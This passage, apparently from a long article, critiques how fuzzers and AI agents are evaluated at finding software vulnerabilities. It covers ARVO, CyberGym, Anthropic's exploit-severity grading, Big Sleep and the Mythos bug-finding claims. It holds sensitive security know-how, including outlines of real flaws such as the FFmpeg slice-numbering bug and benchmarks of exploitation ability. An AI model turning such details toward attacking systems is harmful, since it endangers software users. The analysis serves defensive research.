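Running the fuzzer for longer added very little. The choice of model and the feedback it received mattered much more, and about equally. Seeds had a similar effect. In a separate experiment with fixed harnesses, the seeds that FuzzAgent had collected raised coverage by 20 percent compared with no seeds. Researchers who give a new system better seeds than its rivals could therefore mistake the added coverage for an improvement in the harnesses.

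Language models add a second source of chance. Lyu and colleagues generated harnesses five times for each library and fuzzed each set five times. The coefficient of variation (the spread relative to the average) was 10.1 percent between FuzzAgent's sets of harnesses but only 1.3 percent between fuzzing trials of the same set. PromptFuzz and PromeFuzz showed the same pattern. Most advice on trials assumes that only the fuzzing is repeated, which misses most of the variation.

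This may explain another conflict between published results. The PromeFuzz paper reported 1.22 times the coverage of PromptFuzz, but Lyu and colleagues measured 0.95 times. The formula in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* implies that, with a variation of 10 percent, a comparison would need about 27 rounds of harness generation per system to reliably detect a 10 percent improvement on one library. The papers on PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz used one round each.

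## Tests of AI systems built from fuzzing data

In the systems described so far, a language model writes a harness and an ordinary fuzzer then looks for inputs that crash the program. A model can also search for bugs directly. Working as an agent, it reads the code, guesses where a fault might be, writes an input, runs the program on it and tries again. Testing how well agents do this raises the same difficulties as comparing fuzzers. Researchers need programs with known bugs and a way to tell which bug an input triggered.

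OSS-Fuzz has been collecting suitable bugs since 2016. Each closed report includes an input that crashed one version of a program and apparently didn't crash a later one. But turning these reports into a test took a lot of work, because most of the old versions no longer compile.

### ARVO: making old bugs run again

Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, describe how they rebuilt 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. The name stands for Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities. ARVO processes each report in four steps:

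1. Rebuild the project as it was when OSS-Fuzz found the bug, with every library it depends on set back to the same date.
2. Run the input from the report, which has to crash this version.
3. Rebuild the version that OSS-Fuzz recorded as fixed, which must not crash on the same input.
4. Search the changes between the two versions for the first one that stops the crash, and record it as the fix.

OSS-Fuzz's own tool for reproducing bugs sets back only the main project. It then combines old code with today's libraries, which often don't fit together. The image editor ImageMagick, for example, depends on 15 separate components. Other builds fail because they download something from an address that no longer exists. Mei and colleagues found 53 such missing files over eight years and replaced the necessary ones by hand. They compared the two tools on 100 random bugs:

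| Components in the project | Bugs | Reproduced by OSS-Fuzz's tool | Reproduced by ARVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 or more | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 81 |

A test made with the older tool would therefore have left out all the most complicated projects.

The work also found errors in 1,519 (15 percent) of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz reports. Some crashes could not be repeated reliably, and some bugs were fixed at a different time than recorded. More than 300 inputs still crashed the newest version of the program, although OSS-Fuzz had marked the bugs as fixed. In one case, OSS-Fuzz recorded an edit to a README file as the fix for a buffer overflow, but the real fix came almost two years later. Closing a report also makes it public, so attackers could have read about this bug before it was fixed.

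ARVO's records of fixes also contain errors. Mei and colleagues checked 300 of them by hand and estimate that 89.4 percent are right. In most of the errors, the recorded change stopped the crash without repairing the bug, for instance by altering the harness. Accuracy could be lower across the whole dataset, because the estimate covers only bugs that also appear in another database. Those bugs come from much simpler projects, with an average of 0.83 dependencies compared with 4.05 for ARVO as a whole.

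The dataset also contains 1,550 duplicates, which are bugs that share a fix with another bug. Without them, there are about 4,600 separate fixes. Mei and colleagues keep and label the duplicates because a second crashing input helps check whether a patch works. Anyone who uses ARVO to count bugs has to remove them first.

ARVO can also automate part of what Magma's developers did by hand. It picks one version of a program, puts other known bugs back into it, and keeps the bugs that the original inputs still trigger. On the document software Ghostscript, it restored 45 of 177 vulnerabilities. Of the other 132, 63 were hidden behind a shallower bug that crashed the program first. In 42 cases the original input no longer worked, and in 27 ARVO could not cleanly undo the fix. ARVO's task is easier than Magma's because ARVO normally chooses the version that can hold the most bugs, while Magma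 uses a recent one.

### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on bugs found by OSS-Fuzz. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. The researchers took 1,368 of them from an earlier version of ARVO and collected 139 newer bugs themselves.

In each task, the agent has to produce a proof of vulnerability, given a description of the bug and the program's source code from before the fix. The typical program has about 387,000 lines of code. A language model wrote the description by rephrasing the developer's note on the fix, and half of the descriptions have 24 words or fewer. The agent can try inputs on a copy of the program built with sanitizers and revise them based on the results.

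CyberGym then runs the input on the program before and after the fix:

| Before the fix | After the fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Success |
| Crash | Crash | Failure (a different bug, or an incomplete fix) |
| No crash | Either | Failure |

Klees and colleagues also identified bugs in cxxfilt by which fix stopped the crash. If one change repaired three bugs, an input that triggered any of them would count as a success. Wang and colleagues therefore removed tasks whose notes mentioned several repairs. They also removed duplicates that shared a fix and crashed in a similar way.

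The first scores were low. With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, succeeding on 17.9 percent of the tasks. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with a lot of it. Three models trained specifically to repair ordinary software bugs each scored 2 percent or less.

GPT-4.1 solved about 9 percent of the tasks with the description and 3.5 percent without it. Agents also did worse when the original crashing input was long. They solved only about 10 percent of tasks where it exceeded 100 bytes, and these tasks made up two-thirds of the test.

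Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four agent programs, which had similar scores. Together the four solved 18.4 percent of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. The researchers conclude that the agents have complementary abilities. This may be true, but language models' output is partly random, as fuzzers' is, so four attempts by the same agent would also have solved more tasks than a single attempt. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from differences between the agents.

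To show that the tasks are difficult, Wang and colleagues write that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. This misreads Keller and colleagues, whose figure is the time from a bug's introduction to its fix.

Fuzzers had already found every bug that CyberGym took from OSS-Fuzz, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find bugs that fuzzers miss. Sanitizers can detect all of these OSS-Fuzz bugs, most of which are memory errors. A directed fuzzer would be a natural baseline for the main task, but the main results compare only AI agents.

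### From 18 to 84 percent

Scores rose very quickly. The last three rows below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report that the company published with the model in June 2026:

| Model | Triggered the right bug | Caused any crash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 17.9% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 95.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 97.1% |
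| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 99.4% |

The set-ups were not identical, but a rise this large must mostly reflect better models.

The two columns also show why the test is no longer useful. Mythos 5 failed 16.2 percent of the tasks, but in nearly all of these it crashed the program through a bug other than the one described. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug. It also suspects that the instructions don't make clear enough that only the described bug counts. The highest achievable score may therefore be well below 100 percent, and Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated.

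By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym for this reason, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. LAVA-M became too easy in about two years, largely because developers learned to match its constants. CyberGym became too easy in little more than a year, and no comparable trick explains the scores on it.

The Anthropic scores come from one attempt at each task. Relying on one attempt matters less here than in a comparison of fuzzers on a few programs, because chance largely averages out over 1,507 tasks. The standard error of Mythos 5's score would be about one percentage point if the tasks were independent, but it is somewhat larger because many tasks come from the same projects. The 0.7-point difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance, while the difference of about five points between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 is probably real.

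Two later tests start from similar data. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects and tests whether an agent can find, trigger and repair the bug. ExploitGym, which Anthropic describes as a follow-on to CyberGym, gives the model an input that already triggers a bug and tests whether the model can use the crash to take control of the program.

### Could the models remember the answers?

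OSS-Fuzz's bug reports and fixes are public, so a model's training data may include them. Ordinary fuzzers don't have this problem, although their developers can tune them to a known set of bugs.

Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing bugs that became public before and after each model's training data ended:

| Model | Solved, older bugs | Solved, newer bugs | Number of newer bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
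| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 142 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% | 8.0% | 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% | 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer bugs. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the newer groups are too small to rule out a moderate one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11 of its 88 newer bugs, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 21 percent. GPT-4.1's rate fell by almost half, but this could be chance (p = 0.13).

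The test can't be repeated with recent models. CyberGym's newest bugs date from April 2025, and Claude Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, so none of the bugs are new to that model. Memory probably doesn't explain most of the rise to 84 percent, because older models had also been trained on many of the bugs and still failed. But a stronger model might make better use of what it has memorized.

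In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked the model to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, and it sometimes referred to published explanations of how to do so. They say this is a large part of why Anthropic turned to previously unreported bugs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Planting new bugs is another way to keep the answers out of the training data. DARPA did this for its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. Its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had used small programs written for the contest, but this time the organisers put the bugs into real open-source projects in C and Java. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair the bugs without human help. Mei and colleagues report that several teams had used ARVO as a benchmark.

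DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

The 54 include every planted bug that at least one of the seven systems found, so a single system probably found fewer. The planted bugs may also have been easier to find than accidental ones. A model that saw the original code during training might also have a slight advantage, because it could notice that someone had changed it.

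The 18 unplanted vulnerabilities are better evidence that the systems work on real software.

### Grading crashes by severity

About half of the OSS-Fuzz reports that Ding and Le Goues studied were for faults that only stop a program or slow it down. A test that counts crashes scores these the same as a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer. Anthropic's internal test, which the company also calls OSS-Fuzz, instead grades the worst crash a model can produce. The lowest of its five grades is for a basic crash, and the highest is for taking control of which code the program runs next.

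The model starts from an OSS-Fuzz harness and receives no hint about where a bug might be. In the version Carlini and colleagues describe, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 harnesses from roughly 1,000 projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached the first grade between 150 and 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two grades and a handful at the next two. It reached the highest grade on ten fully patched programs.

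Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many crashes as the older models, depending on whether the older models' first-grade totals include their second-grade crashes. The increase in severity is more striking, as neither older model caused a crash above the third grade.

The 595 crashes may come from far fewer bugs, because the count treats each harness separately and several harnesses for one project often hit the same bug. Such duplicates would affect all three models.

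Anthropic's 2026 system cards use a smaller version with about 830 harnesses from 228 projects. All of these harnesses have known crashing inputs, which the model doesn't see:

| Model | Any memory-safety crash | Second grade or higher | Programs with the highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 18.2% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 31.1% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 32.4% | 13 |
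| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | Not given | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | Not given | 17 |

Mythos Preview crashed fewer than one in ten of the 7,000 harnesses but more than three-quarters of these 830. The model was the same, so almost all of the difference comes from the choice of harnesses. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the model would find a bug in ordinary software.

Every harness in the smaller version has at least one known crash, so a model that finds none has missed something. Mythos 5 found no crash on a fifth of the harnesses (about 166). This is one of the few direct measurements of what a leading model fails to find. The system cards don't explain where the known crashing inputs came from. If earlier models supplied them, the rate would be biased, because the test would leave out bugs that such models can't find.

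Some differences in the table are too small to mean anything. The difference between 17 programs and 13, which Anthropic describes as a step up, could easily be chance if each model had one run per harness. The difference between 17 and 4 is much less likely to be chance. The crash rates of the three newest models are practically identical.

This pattern suggests that recent models have improved more at exploiting bugs than at finding them, or that the remaining crashes are unusually hard to find. The test can't fully separate the two skills, because a model has to find a bug before it can exploit it. Epoch AI still thinks the test may be the closest thing to an unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities in source code.

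### Big Sleep and 150 hours of fuzzing

The tests above mostly use bugs that fuzzers can find. Developers of AI systems have also claimed that their systems find bugs that fuzzers miss. In an early and unusually well-documented case, Google reported in November 2024 that its language-model agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, the database program. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release.

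SQLite was one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, so Google investigated why fuzzing had missed the bug. The OSS-Fuzz harness didn't include the SQLite extension that contained the bug. Google then fuzzed a build that included the extension with AFL for 150 processor-hours and still didn't find the bug.

This is a better comparison than most, because the team reported the fuzzing effort and gave the fuzzer a harness that could reach the bug. But 150 processor-hours is about six ordinary 24-hour trials, fewer than the ten that Schloegel and colleagues recommend. The team also gave Big Sleep, but not the fuzzer, recent changes to SQLite as a starting point. Google itself thought a fuzzer built specifically for the program would probably be at least as effective.

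One bug that a fuzzer missed can't show which method is better overall. For that, Google would also have needed to count the bugs that AFL finds and Big Sleep misses.

### The cases from 2026

Carlini and colleagues make stronger claims for Mythos Preview. They describe a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, the video software, that "every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code" had missed. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and numbers them. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 slices reaches a number that also serves as the marker for "no slice", and the program confuses the two.

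Fuzzers would plausibly miss this flaw, because a coverage-guided fuzzer gets no reward for going from 10 slices to 11, just as it gets none for approaching the one image width that triggers the libpng bug in Magma. But Carlini and colleagues don't report a fuzzing experiment, so nobody knows how much fuzzing of this code had failed to find the flaw, or whether a harness with larger inputs would have found it. They also consider the flaw hard to exploit and don't rate it as critical.

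The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. At the prices that FuzzBench's developers reported, the same money would pay for several experiments with 20 trials of each fuzzer. Those experiments might not have found the bug, since years of fuzzing hadn't, but they would have allowed a comparison with equal budgets.

Carlini and colleagues are careful about costs in another case. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost just under $20,000, and the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the total isn't the cost of finding one bug either.

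These cases also favour the newer method, as FuzzAgent's did, because developers had already fixed most of the bugs in this software that fuzzers find easily.

### Are new bugs really new?

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that finds a previously unknown vulnerability can't have got it from its training data. This is a good reason to test models on new bugs rather than CyberGym's, though there are exceptions.

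One of Anthropic's most prominent examples is a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. According to flyingpenguin (2026), a security blog that is very critical of Anthropic, the same flaw was fixed in 2007 in code that FreeBSD shares with other software, but nobody applied the fix to FreeBSD. The model could have seen the repaired version in training and noticed the difference. This shows only that the model could have remembered the fix, so flyingpenguin goes too far in calling the result recall instead of discovery. Finding a missing fix is also useful whether or not memory helped.

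AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* also questions the same example. It reports that all eight other models it tested detected the FreeBSD flaw, including a small open model that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). This suggests that recognising the flaw doesn't require a leading model. But recognising a fault in selected code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so this doesn't show that the small models would have discovered it. AISLE also sells a competing product for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, based on an approach in which the system around the model matters more than the model.

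### From candidates to confirmed bugs

When Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, it said the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Such totals need the same checks as the CVE lists in fuzzing papers. flyingpenguin counts 23,019 vulnerabilities reported by June 2026. People had verified 1,752 (8 percent) of them, and only 75 of the reported vulnerabilities had demonstrated fixes.

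The low number of fixes is weak evidence that the reports are wrong, because Anthropic sends them out gradually to avoid overwhelming maintainers, and repairs take time. The number of reports that people have verified is a better measure of what the model has been shown to find, and the rest are still unconfirmed.

For memory errors, the model's findings are easier to check, because the model can supply an input that makes AddressSanitizer report a fault. Carlini and colleagues say that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and report that Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that an earlier model had found in Firefox. "Perfectly" is too strong, because harnesses that misuse a library also cause genuine sanitizer reports, as happened with the false crashes in libaom and LibRaw. The Firefox result probably depends on testing the program realistically as well as on the sanitizer.

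A bug's severity is harder to check than its existence. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a less favourable review of 27 findings, in which 14 had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. The two groups of findings differ, and 27 is a small sample, so the model's true accuracy is uncertain. Anyone publishing a list of "high-severity" bugs should at least state who assigned the ratings.

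A count of crashes can shrink when researchers check it. In Wang and colleagues' CyberGym tests, agents trying to reproduce old bugs generated 759 inputs that still crashed the program after the fix. Thirty-five of these also crashed the newest version, and the researchers sorted them by hand and found nine new vulnerabilities. In another 18 cases, the original fix was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 OSS-Fuzz projects without giving them any bug descriptions. GPT-4.1's 16 crashes came from seven new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5's 56 crashes came from 22. Both models found four of these, so the search added 25 and brought the total to 34. GPT-5 had also done better on CyberGym, so they conclude that the test predicts how well a model finds new bugs. With only two models, the rankings had a one in two chance of agreeing even if the scores were unrelated.

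### More bugs, or more money?

Companies found far more vulnerabilities after the release of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted those rated high or critical at 21 large organisations. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

Spending rose at the same time, so the rise doesn't show how much better the new model is. Project Glasswing offered participants up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same spending. A fuzzer also finds more bugs when it runs on more machines, even if the fuzzer itself hasn't improved. To measure the model's contribution, someone would have to run an older and a newer model on the same software with the same budget.

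The evidence is clearer for exploiting known vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure this ability, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months). It concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the main improvements there may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs matter.

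Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of code in curl, the download tool, according to daniel.haxx.se (2026), the blog of curl's lead maintainer. The resulting report described curl as one of the most fuzzed and audited C programs in existence, and curl's developers had already used several other AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

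Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. The fuzzers and paid audits may have found some of it instead, and curl may also contain vulnerabilities that all of these methods missed.
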